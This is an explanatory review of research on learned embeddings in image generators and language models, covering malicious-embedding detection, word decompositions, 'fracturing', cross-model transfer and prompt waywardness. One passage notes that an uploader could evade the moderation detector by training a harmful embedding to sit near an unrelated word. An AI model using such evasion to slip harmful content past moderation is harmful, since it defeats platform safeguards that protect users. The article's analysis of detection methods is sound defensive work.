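Users share learned embeddings as small files on websites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. The uploader provides a description and sample pictures, either of which may be false. A file described as a toy duck may produce gore, and normally someone has to generate at least one image to find out.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Malicious Concepts Without Image Generation in AI-Generated Content (AIGC)*, try to identify the content from the file alone. Their system, Concept QuickLook, trains a classifier on embeddings with known classes, such as "dog", "car" or "NSFW" (sexual or violent content). For a pair of embeddings with cosine similarity s, the training loss is

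(1 − s)² if they belong to the same class

max(0, s − a)² if they belong to different classes

where a is the highest similarity that different classes may have without a penalty. The platform can then compare the predicted class with the uploader's description. It can also compare an unknown file with confirmed examples of a class and accept it if the nearest one is close enough.

The researchers collected 500 files from the two websites and trained 300 themselves. About 120 of the 800 were harmful, and two thirds of those were their own, with sets of gore images as one source. They compared the classifier with a search for the most similar stored embedding and with a check that generates an image:

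| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on unseen concepts | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept QuickLook | 97.8% | 77.5% | 1.5 seconds |
| Most similar stored embedding | 88.3% | 65.3% | 1 second |
| Generated image | 90.0% | 72.4% | 15 seconds |

The 97.8 per cent figure may count how often the system names the right class. It probably doesn't measure how often the system correctly separates harmful files from harmless ones, because Xu and colleagues also report that it wrongly flagged 11.3 per cent of negative cases and missed 20.1 per cent of positive ones. With those error rates, the accuracy of a single yes-or-no decision can't exceed 88.7 per cent, whatever the mix of files.

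If the error rates do describe the detection of harmful files, then out of 1,000 uploads, ten of them harmful, the system would catch eight of the harmful files and also flag about 111 harmless ones. The researchers propose sending doubtful cases to human moderators, who would then spend most of their time on false alarms.

The plain search row is perhaps the most interesting evidence about what embeddings contain, because the search involves no training yet usually finds a stored embedding of the right class. Learned vectors for dogs evidently lie closer to one another than to vectors for cars, even if they have all drifted away from the word "dog". Part of this similarity may come from the starting word, because people often start textual inversion from the name of the class. Starting every embedding from the same word, as Wang and colleagues did in their recognition test, would show how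 much of the similarity comes from the photographs.

Accuracy falls by 20 points on unseen concepts, so the classifier depends heavily on having similar embeddings in its training data. The classifier also depends on the version of Stable Diffusion. Versions 1.5 and 2.0 have different text encoders, and embeddings of the same class from the two versions matched no better than embeddings of different classes. Files with six vectors were easier to classify than files with one.

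Small random changes to an embedding barely reduced the detector's accuracy, and larger ones reduced it gradually. The researchers also tried a single step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. A determined uploader could go much further than these tests, for instance by training an embedding to stay close to that of an unrelated word.

Even a correct prediction is coarse. The output for an embedding of one particular Shiba Inu is "dog". That would show if a description of the embedding was false, but not that the embedding had also learned a sofa.

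### Writing a concept as a sum of words

A more detailed analysis would write the vector as a weighted sum of word embeddings. An exact sum almost certainly exists, because the vocabulary has 49,408 embeddings in a space of 768 dimensions. Any 768 linearly independent embeddings, with positive and negative weights, can produce every vector in that space. A list of 768 weighted words is too long to interpret, so a useful sum needs far fewer.

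Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, present a method called Conceptor, which builds a concept's vector from 50 vocabulary items with non-negative weights:

w∗ = α_1 w_1 + … + α_50 w_50

To find these words, the researchers first generate 100 images of a concept with Stable Diffusion, using the concept's ordinary name. A small network f then assigns a weight f(w) to each token embedding w in the vocabulary. The weighted sum of all the embeddings, w_all, replaces the concept's name in the prompt, and f is trained to lower the denoising loss on the 100 images. A second loss, 1 − cos(w∗, w_all), keeps w∗, the weighted sum of the 50 heaviest words, close in direction to w_all. After training, the researchers keep only those 50 words.

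For "a rapper", the main elements were Tupac, Drake, Khalifa, Weekend, Khaled, "hood" and "hat". The model's typical rapper seems to be largely a mixture of famous ones.

A list of words can look plausible even if the vector doesn't work, so Chefer and colleagues generated 100 new images from each decomposition and compared them with images generated from the original name, using the same starting noise. The table gives averages for 188 concepts, from aeroplanes to "impression of Japanese serenity". Higher is better for CLIP similarity, and lower is better for the other two metrics.

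| Method | CLIP similarity | LPIPS distance | FID, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 86.2 | 0.44 | 9.8 |
| PEZ (a prompt of real tokens) | 79.1 | 0.56 | 18.2 |
| Caption by BLIP-2 | 78.7 | 0.57 | 23.7 |

Two sets of images both generated from the original names had an FID of 7.1, so Conceptor's 9.8 is quite close to the best one could expect. The decompositions were also fairly stable. Across three runs with different images and starting values, 72 to 80 per cent of the ten highest-weighted words stayed the same.

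Changing a word's weight and regenerating the image shows what that word contributes. When the researchers lowered the weight of "stork" in the decomposition of "crane", the shape of the construction crane in the picture changed. A similar test for the orange cat would be to remove "sofa" from its decomposition, if it appeared there, and check whether the sofa disappeared from the pictures.

The words in a decomposition can act differently together than alone, so a reader who saw only the list might misunderstand it. Alone, "link" made the model draw a video game character of that name, but in the decomposition of "bridge" it added a solid connection between the two banks.

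A more serious limit for the study of textual inversion is that Conceptor trains a new vector on images instead of taking an existing one apart. In these experiments, the model itself generated the images, which showed concepts it already had words for. The results show that a readable vector can reproduce such a concept. They don't show what an ordinary learned vector for the same concept encodes, or whether 50 words could describe one particular cat with a notch in its left ear.

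### Prompts made of real tokens

PEZ, the method in the table above, searches for a sequence of existing tokens instead of learning a new vector. Some of the prompts it found were almost as hard to interpret as a learned vector. Chefer and colleagues report "marin, prodigy, sturridge, noneeminem" for "a rapper" and "moderated, humpday, giftideas, shistory" for "Medieval village life".

Yet the images from these prompts were slightly closer to the originals than images from BLIP-2's natural captions, by all three measures in the table. But when people chose the description that best captured a set of pictures, PEZ received only 3.1 per cent of 160 votes, compared with 26.9 per cent for the captions and 70 per cent for Conceptor. The model can evidently generate a recognisable concept from tokens that mean little to a person. So a vector's nearest words may look like nonsense even if the vector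 reliably produces the concept.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POET*, use a search over real tokens for another purpose. Their tool looks for what a generator's pictures have in common, so that it can offer the user more varied ones. It takes ten pictures made from one prompt and repeats the following steps:

1. It replaces each of 15 adjustable vectors with the vocabulary embedding that has the highest cosine similarity.
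2. It passes the resulting real tokens through CLIP and measures their similarity to a random selection of the pictures.
3. It computes the gradient at the real tokens but applies it to the adjustable vectors, so that small changes can accumulate until a different token becomes the nearest.

This method produced "considering experienced beard apostle writing" from pictures generated for the prompt "An ancient artist is composing a piece of work". The phrase is clumsy, but it shows that the generator tends to draw the artist as an old bearded man. Han and colleagues admit that the results include a few gibberish words.

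POET's example is easier to understand than PEZ's, though the published examples are too few to rank the two methods. POET starts from the user's prompt, padded with random tokens, which may help. It also optimizes for similarity as measured by CLIP rather than for low denoising loss. A phrase that CLIP matches well with some pictures may not make the generator reproduce them, and POET's objective doesn't require it to.

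None of these translations achieves the original aim of checking a vector without generating images. Conceptor and POET both work from images, so an experimenter would have to generate some from someone else's embedding before examining it with either method. Both methods do describe regularities that a viewer might overlook, such as a sofa that appears in most of the images.

### Why training rarely finds a readable vector

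Conceptor shows that some vectors reproduce a concept and are also readable by people. Textual inversion usually produces a vector that is many times longer than a word embedding and unlike the embeddings of the relevant words. These findings are compatible because the denoising loss is the same for a readable vector and an unreadable one that predicts the noise equally well. Unreadable vectors are also far more numerous, and an optimiser whose single steps are a third as long as a word embedding soon leaves the region where the word embeddings are.

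Restricting the search to words isn't enough. When Chefer and colleagues learned the weights directly instead of through a network that takes the word embeddings as input, CLIP similarity on a set of professions fell from 87.0 to 78.0. The network gives words with similar embeddings similar weights, which apparently guides the search towards combinations that make sense.

Readable vectors may also be unable to capture everything that unrestricted ones can. For a concept the model already knows, such as "rapper", 50 words work nearly as well as the original name. A particular dog or backpack is harder. With DTI, a stronger pull towards the class word steadily lowered the likeness to the subject, from 0.507 with no pull to 0.278 with the strongest. Capturing an individual therefore probably requires some drift away from the class word. The extreme length seems mostly avoidable, since DTI kept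 the likeness on SANA while holding the length fixed.

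## Constrained training and transfer between models

Ordinary textual inversion usually moves an embedding away from the words that describe its concept. This does not show how much the position matters, because equally good vectors might exist elsewhere. To test this, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models*, forced embeddings to stay near positions chosen in advance during training, using both related and unrelated words. They also moved embeddings into other models to see how much of the concept carried over.

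The experiments used ten randomly chosen concepts from each of four datasets (ImageNet, COCO, PASCAL VOC and the DreamBooth subjects), with eight images per concept. The 40 concepts range from bicycles and bears to one particular toy duck. All three models take a text prompt as input. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates pictures. OWL-v2 draws boxes around objects in a photograph by comparing the prompt's vector with vectors for regions of the picture. The third model, a version of CLIP trained on a filtered dataset, classifies whole photographs.

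For Stable Diffusion, training used the usual denoising loss. For OWL-v2, training raised the cosine similarity between the prompt and the region containing the object, and lowered it for all other regions. For the classifier, training raised the prompt's similarity to photographs of the concept and lowered its similarity to other photographs. The generation score is the share of pictures that a separate model, OpenAI's CLIP, assigns to the right concept. The detection score is mean average precision, a standard measure of how well the predicted boxes match the true ones, and the classification score is accuracy.

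### Keeping an embedding near an anchor word

Each training run starts at the token embedding a of an anchor word. If r is the distance from a to the nearest other token in the vocabulary, the learned vector v must satisfy

‖v − a‖ ≤ δ · r

After each training step, the program checks this condition. If v has moved too far, the program puts it back at the permitted distance, in the same direction from a:

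v ← a + δr · (v − a) / ‖v − a‖

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nearest neighbour of "cat" is 0.40 away and δ = 0.5. Then v can be at most 0.20 from "cat". If a step takes it to 0.30, the program shortens the displacement by a third. Every other word is at least 0.40 from "cat", so it is at least 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 from v, and no word can be closer to v than "cat" is. With δ = 1, v could move all the way to the neighbouring word.

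Trabucco and colleagues used four values of δ (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0) and ten anchor words for each concept, most of them unrelated to it. With 40 concepts and three models, this produced 4,800 embeddings. On all three tasks, performance stopped improving at δ = 0.5, where it was about as good as without the constraint. One embedding whose nearest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a red vase. In several cases, embeddings near two different anchors produced almost identical pictures, as with the toy duck embeddings near "vase" and "candle".

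The researchers call this fracturing. They define it to mean that the vectors that generate a concept form a disconnected set, with parts close to every anchor word tested. The experiment clearly supports the claim about anchors. To show that the set is disconnected, they would also have to test the vectors between two solutions and find that these don't generate the concept.

The score for generated pictures is coarse because OpenAI's CLIP only chooses among the ten concept names in a dataset, so a picture of any vase counts as a correct picture of the particular vase. In the experiments with Directional Textual Inversion, a stronger pull towards the class word made the pictures less like the particular subject, so the anchor constraint may also remove some detail that this score does not measure.

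Each concept in this comparison had four vectors instead of one, which gave the optimiser four times as many numbers to adjust. A single vector might do worse under the same constraint. Training ran for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, so the Adam optimiser could change each number by only about 0.1 in total. The unconstrained embeddings were therefore probably much shorter than those that textual inversion produces at its usual settings.

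### What it means for "cat" to be the nearest word

The constraint uses Euclidean distance, which is a poor measure of similarity in meaning. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* showed that the token closest to "apple" by this measure is an invisible formatting character. The distance r is therefore often the distance to a junk token, so v may stay near its anchor without being similar to it in meaning.

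A rough calculation suggests that it also stays near in direction. In the earlier example with invented lengths, "apple" had length 0.4 and a rare token lay about 0.43 away. With δ = 0.5, v could be at most 0.215 from "apple", so the angle between them could be no more than

arcsin(0.215 / 0.4) ≈ 33°

This corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.84, compared with only 0.4 between "pear" and "apple" in that example. If real embeddings have similar proportions, v is close to its anchor word by either measure but can still generate something else entirely.

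Anyone who identifies an embedding by its nearest word can therefore be badly wrong about what it generates. Xu and colleagues' detector compares embeddings with other learned embeddings rather than with words, so it might still catch an embedding that lies next to "duck" but generates gore.

### Cutting the text encoder short

Trabucco and colleagues tested where in the text encoder the anchor word turns into the target concept. They gave the image generator the output of only the encoder's first N blocks, for different values of N. One embedding had learned to generate sombreros while staying close to "strawberry". Stable Diffusion generated strawberries when only the early blocks were used, and sombreros only when nearly all the blocks were.

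Plots of the encoder's activations changed in the same way. In early layers, the points clustered by anchor word, so embeddings that had started from "strawberry" lay together even if they stood for different concepts. By the last layer, the points clustered by concept. Embeddings transferred from the classifier to Stable Diffusion did not come to cluster by concept.

One interpretation of the disagreement between early and late layers is that the embedding is a perturbation aimed at the last layers. However, part of the disagreement follows from constraining the embedding to be close to "strawberry". Each block adds its output to its input, so a vector that starts close to "strawberry" stays fairly close until the blocks have added enough to separate the two.

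Ordinary words would be a useful control. The token embedding for "bat" is the same in "a baseball bat" as in a sentence about the animal, so the encoder has to use "baseball" to work out which meaning applies. If the early layers also produce an animal for "a baseball bat", a late change of meaning is normal and would not distinguish learned embeddings from words.

### Fitting a map between two vocabularies

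Trabucco and colleagues estimated a translation for moving embeddings between separately trained models, using words that appear in both models' vocabularies. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and OWL-v2 share more than 40,000 such words.

Let each row of a matrix Y be a word's embedding in the source model, and the same row of X its embedding in the receiving model. The aim is to find the matrix T that makes YT as close as possible to X, by minimising ‖X − YT‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

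−2Yᵀ(X − YT) = 0

YᵀY T = YᵀX

T = (YᵀY)⁻¹ YᵀX

A learned vector v, written as a row, becomes vT in the receiving model.

This map can discard information even when it translates ordinary words perfectly. Suppose the source model has two numbers per word, the receiving model has one, and they share four words:

| Word | Source embedding | Receiving embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.1) | 2 |
| B | (1, −0.1) | 2 |
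| C | (−1, 0.1) | −2 |
| D | (−1, −0.1) | −2 |

The formula gives T = (2, 0)ᵀ, so the map doubles the first number and ignores the second. Suppose textual inversion starts at word A and learns the vector (1, 0.5), which differs from word A's vector only in the second number. The map sends both vectors to 2, so it loses what textual inversion learned.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the same thing can happen in any direction along which ordinary words vary little, or vary inconsistently between the two models. If the receiving model also has narrower embeddings, some loss is certain. For example, a linear map from 1,024 dimensions to 768 sends at least 256 independent directions to zero.

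Trabucco and colleagues report that transferred embeddings end up at the nearest word in both models' vocabularies and lose the fine detail. A map fitted only to words could produce this result whether or not the detail was information about the concept.

### Why failed transfer says little about sums of words

The researchers also use the map to argue that the embedding for an orange cat is not the sum of the embeddings for "orange" and "cat". A linear map preserves sums, so if it were, its translation would be the sum of the two words' translations and should work about as well as they do. Most learned embeddings transferred badly, so they conclude that simple combinations of word embeddings cannot express them.

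The argument works for short sums but not for long ones. Suppose v = Σ α_i w_i, and the map sends each word w_i to its true counterpart w_i′ plus a small error e_i. Then

vT = Σ α_i w_i′ + Σ α_i e_i

For a sum of two words with weights of about 1, the total error stays small. A sum of several hundred words can express almost any vector, but it may need large positive and negative weights. The word vectors then largely cancel out, while their errors may not. Failed transfer is therefore evidence only that the learned vector isn't a short, simple sum of words. It also applies only to the vectors that training finds, since Chefer and colleagues' Conceptor built working vectors from 50 words.

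### How much survives the transfer

For each pair of tasks, the table shows the best result among the four datasets, as a percentage of the score that the receiving model reaches with embeddings trained directly for its own task.

| Embedding trained for | Used for generation | Used for detection | Used for classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | – | 28 (ImageNet) | 59 (COCO) |
| Detection | 30 (PASCAL) | – | 26 (COCO) |
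| Classification | 84 (PASCAL) | 28 (ImageNet) | – |

In COCO and PASCAL, the ten starting words are the names of the ten concepts, so one run in ten starts from the right word. Even if the transfer erased everything except the starting word, generation would still produce the right object about 10 per cent of the time. Embeddings transferred from classification to generation score 84 per cent, far above this baseline, so much of what they encode reaches Stable Diffusion. Those transferred from detection score 30 per cent, so much less of their score could have come from training.

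Transfer mostly preserves an object's class. In the published examples, embeddings from the classifier made Stable Diffusion draw common PASCAL objects correctly but missed the details of particular DreamBooth subjects. These details may never have been in the embeddings, because a classifier's embedding only needs to encode "duck" to separate a toy duck from candles, boots and clocks. Embeddings learned in Stable Diffusion itself did capture the details.

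The anchor constraint made transfer worse. Embeddings held within δ < 1 of their anchor usually transferred poorly, even when they performed as well as any others in the model they were trained on. An embedding's position therefore seems to affect how well it works in other models, though it hardly matters for the original task.

A fairer map might use learned embeddings as well as words. An experimenter could train embeddings for the same concepts in both models, fit the map to those pairs, and test it on new concepts. Fracturing makes this difficult, because each concept has many possible embeddings in each model and it is unclear which to pair.

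### The comparison with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, usually a picture, with a small change that makes a model give the wrong output. For example, a classifier may label a picture a gibbon when it still looks like a panda to people. Trabucco and colleagues argue that learned embeddings resemble these small changes, because a small shift from an unrelated word's embedding is enough to generate a new concept, the shift acts mainly on late layers, and it differs from model to model.

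The comparison fits in one respect. If people take an embedding's nearest word as its meaning, an embedding next to "cat" that generates a vase contradicts that meaning, much as the classifier's label contradicts what people see in the picture.

But people can look at the panda and see that the classifier is wrong, whereas they can't tell by looking at a vector of numbers whether it represents a cat or a vase. The only available evidence of what it represents in Stable Diffusion is what Stable Diffusion generates from it, which is pictures of the vase. The pictures also reproduce details of a particular object, and a CLIP model that wasn't used in training recognises the concept in them. An adversarial change that only exploited a weakness in one classifier would be unlikely to produce either result.

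An embedding may capture a concept even if many other embeddings work as well. "An orange cat" and "a ginger cat" are different inputs with nearly the same meaning. The toy duck embeddings trained near "vase" and "candle" are a more extreme case. The two vectors are far apart but led to almost the same picture, so for that prompt they are nearly synonyms in this model.

The size of the shift is also less striking than it sounds. In the calculation above, a shift of half the distance to the nearest token could turn the embedding by up to 33 degrees. Relative to the input, that is a much larger change than the pixel changes people fail to notice.

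Failed transfer has at least two possible causes. The map may lose information, or the embedding may lack what the new task needs. The teapot experiment by Perera and colleagues used no map, because the same frozen CLIP text encoder served both generation and recognition. The embedding from ordinary textual inversion still failed at recognition, so a lossy map cannot be the only cause of such failures.

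With the classification loss added at a thousandth of the weight of the denoising loss, CLIP recognised all pictures of the learned teapot and 93.3 per cent of the others, and the embedding could still generate the teapot. This is one concept in one model, but it shows that a single embedding can work for both recognition and generation. Some of the many vectors with a similar denoising loss also work for recognition, but ordinary textual inversion does not favour them. That seems a better description of the problem than "adversarial", which implies that the embedding's success in its own model is spurious.

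### Wayward prompts in language models

Something very similar happens in models that process only text. A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors placed before the input of a frozen language model to make it perform a task. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, while keeping them close to a text of the researchers' choice. They minimised

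ℓ(p) + γ · ‖p − p_d‖² / L

where ℓ(p) is the loss on the task, p_d contains the token embeddings of the chosen text, and L is its length in tokens. They usually set γ to 0.01. Unlike the anchor constraint, this penalty sets no fixed limit, so afterwards they converted each vector to its closest token (by dot product) and measured how much of the chosen text came back.

In one experiment, researchers trained prompts to perform a task while reading as a chosen, unrelated text. They used 62 such texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. One prompt for classifying film reviews, for example, read as a line of computer code. Across five classification tasks, at least 94 per cent of the chosen text could typically be recovered from the trained prompt, while accuracy fell by less than about 2 per cent in relative terms. The main exception was classifying questions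 by type, where 86 per cent of the text was recovered.

Prompts held close to a correct description of the task did no better than those held close to irrelevant texts, with average accuracy losses of 1.6 per cent and 1.5 per cent respectively.

In Khashabi and colleagues' explanation of this, each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors in the embedding space, and a deep network can turn small differences between those vectors into large differences in its output. Consistent with this, the loss of accuracy on film reviews fell from 1.2 per cent with the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to 0.2 per cent with the largest (1.5 billion).

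The same explanation probably applies to fracturing. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is also a deep transformer with a learned vector at its input, and in the truncation test a small initial difference grows from layer to layer.

Length may affect the two cases differently. With texts of only four tokens, the language model's prompts could not both stay close to the chosen text and keep their accuracy, and less than 60 per cent of the text was recovered. Trabucco and colleagues also used four vectors and did not have this problem. The tasks and constraints differ too much to say why.

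The few words that changed in the language model's prompts were sometimes informative. When the task was to judge reviews, "passive" became "terrible" in a sentence ending in "passive sheep", and accuracy was 2.4 points higher than for the prompt that kept "passive". The nearest words may therefore sometimes contain a clue, but a reader would have to know which of them had changed.

### Moving a prompt to a newer version

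Embeddings transfer poorly between separately trained models, but this does not settle whether an embedding still works after its own model is updated. Embeddings, including negative ones, can move between the version 1 checkpoints of Stable Diffusion, which share a text encoder. Transfer to a newer model with a changed encoder is harder.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested this with vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text. The researchers trained one to three vectors for Qwen3-VL-8B on each of 20 detection datasets, which included aerial and industrial photographs. They then used the same vectors in Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model from the same family, without a map or further training.

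The newer model's average detection score rose from 9.9 to 10.7 out of 100. The same prompts scored 14.7 in the model they were trained for, so the transfer closed about 17 per cent of the gap between 9.9 and 14.7. Scores rose on 13 datasets, by 2.9 points on average, and fell on the other seven, by 3.1 points.

The researchers also tried transferring the prompts as text. They had the older model describe the objects it was detecting while the learned vectors were active, condensed its descriptions into a written instruction, and gave that to the newer model. The raw vectors outperformed the written instruction on 18 of 20 datasets, averaging 11.6 compared with 9.3. So the vectors carried useful information that the descriptions missed, even in a model they weren't trained for.

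This comparison makes the vectors look better than they are, because the written instructions did worse than the newer model's reported average with no learned prompt (9.9). The paper also gives two averages for the transferred vectors, 10.7 and 11.6, which differ by more than the gain of 0.8. Most results come from single runs, although scores varied by 20 to 28 per cent between random seeds. The researchers also used the test data to select which prompts to transfer. Winning on 18 of 20 datasets is unlikely to be chance alone, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

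This result does not necessarily conflict with the poor transfer that Trabucco and colleagues found. Two versions from one model family may have similar embedding spaces, and the task stayed the same. Moving from Stable Diffusion to OWL-v2, however, changes both the model and the task. Trabucco and colleagues also cite earlier work in which some soft prompts transferred between language models with the same architecture.

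The vision-language experiment also suggests that the nearest words may not show what learned vectors contain. When the query omitted the class name, the learned vectors had to stand in for it. Their nearest words were still close to the blank space where training started, but their nearest image patches showed the object. This comparison is possible because the model places image patches and words in the same input sequence. Stable Diffusion's text encoder receives no image patches, so an embedding there could contain visual information that a list of nearest words would not reveal.

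### Other text encoders

All the diffusion results on fracturing come from one model with a CLIP text encoder. Many newer image generators use T5, a language model trained only on text, or a more recent language model. No published experiment seems to have repeated the anchor constraint or the linear map on such a generator.

The closest work tests only whether textual inversion works there. Baker (2024), in *BRAT*, combined Stable Diffusion 1.4's image generator with a version of T5, using a pretrained adapter to convert the encoder's outputs. On 30 subjects, ordinary textual inversion gave these CLIP similarities:

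| Text encoder | Similarity to training images | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.780 | 0.203 |
| T5 with adapter | 0.604 | 0.274 |

Images generated with the T5 embeddings matched the prompt better but the subject less closely. This looks like a different point on the familiar trade-off between the two, but the adapter may have caused part of the difference.

Textual inversion failed to capture the subjects at all with two larger encoders, the T5 model used by the generator PixArt and the language model Llama 2, even with three times as much training. The failure may be due to the learning rate, since Baker tried only two values, 0.08 and 0.4, and a suitable rate depends on the scale of a model's embeddings. Textual inversion did work on SANA, whose text encoder is also a language model, so using a language model as the encoder does not in itself prevent the method from working.

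*Investigating the Invertibility of Multimodal Latent Spaces* (2025) worked back from images to text representations in Flux.1-dev, a generator that uses both T5 and CLIP. It optimised ten vectors of 4,096 numbers each, plus one of 768 that summarises the prompt, and compared each with every token in the vocabulary by cosine similarity. These vectors replace the text encoders' outputs, so they bypass the layers in which, according to the truncation test, "strawberry" becomes a sombrero. This kind of experiment therefore cannot show whether fracturing occurs at the input of T5.

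Waywardness increased with model size in GPT-2, so fracturing may be at least as easy to produce with the large encoders of current generators. But those GPT-2 models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were classifying film reviews, and nobody seems to have tested whether the trend holds for a generator with a T5 or language-model encoder.
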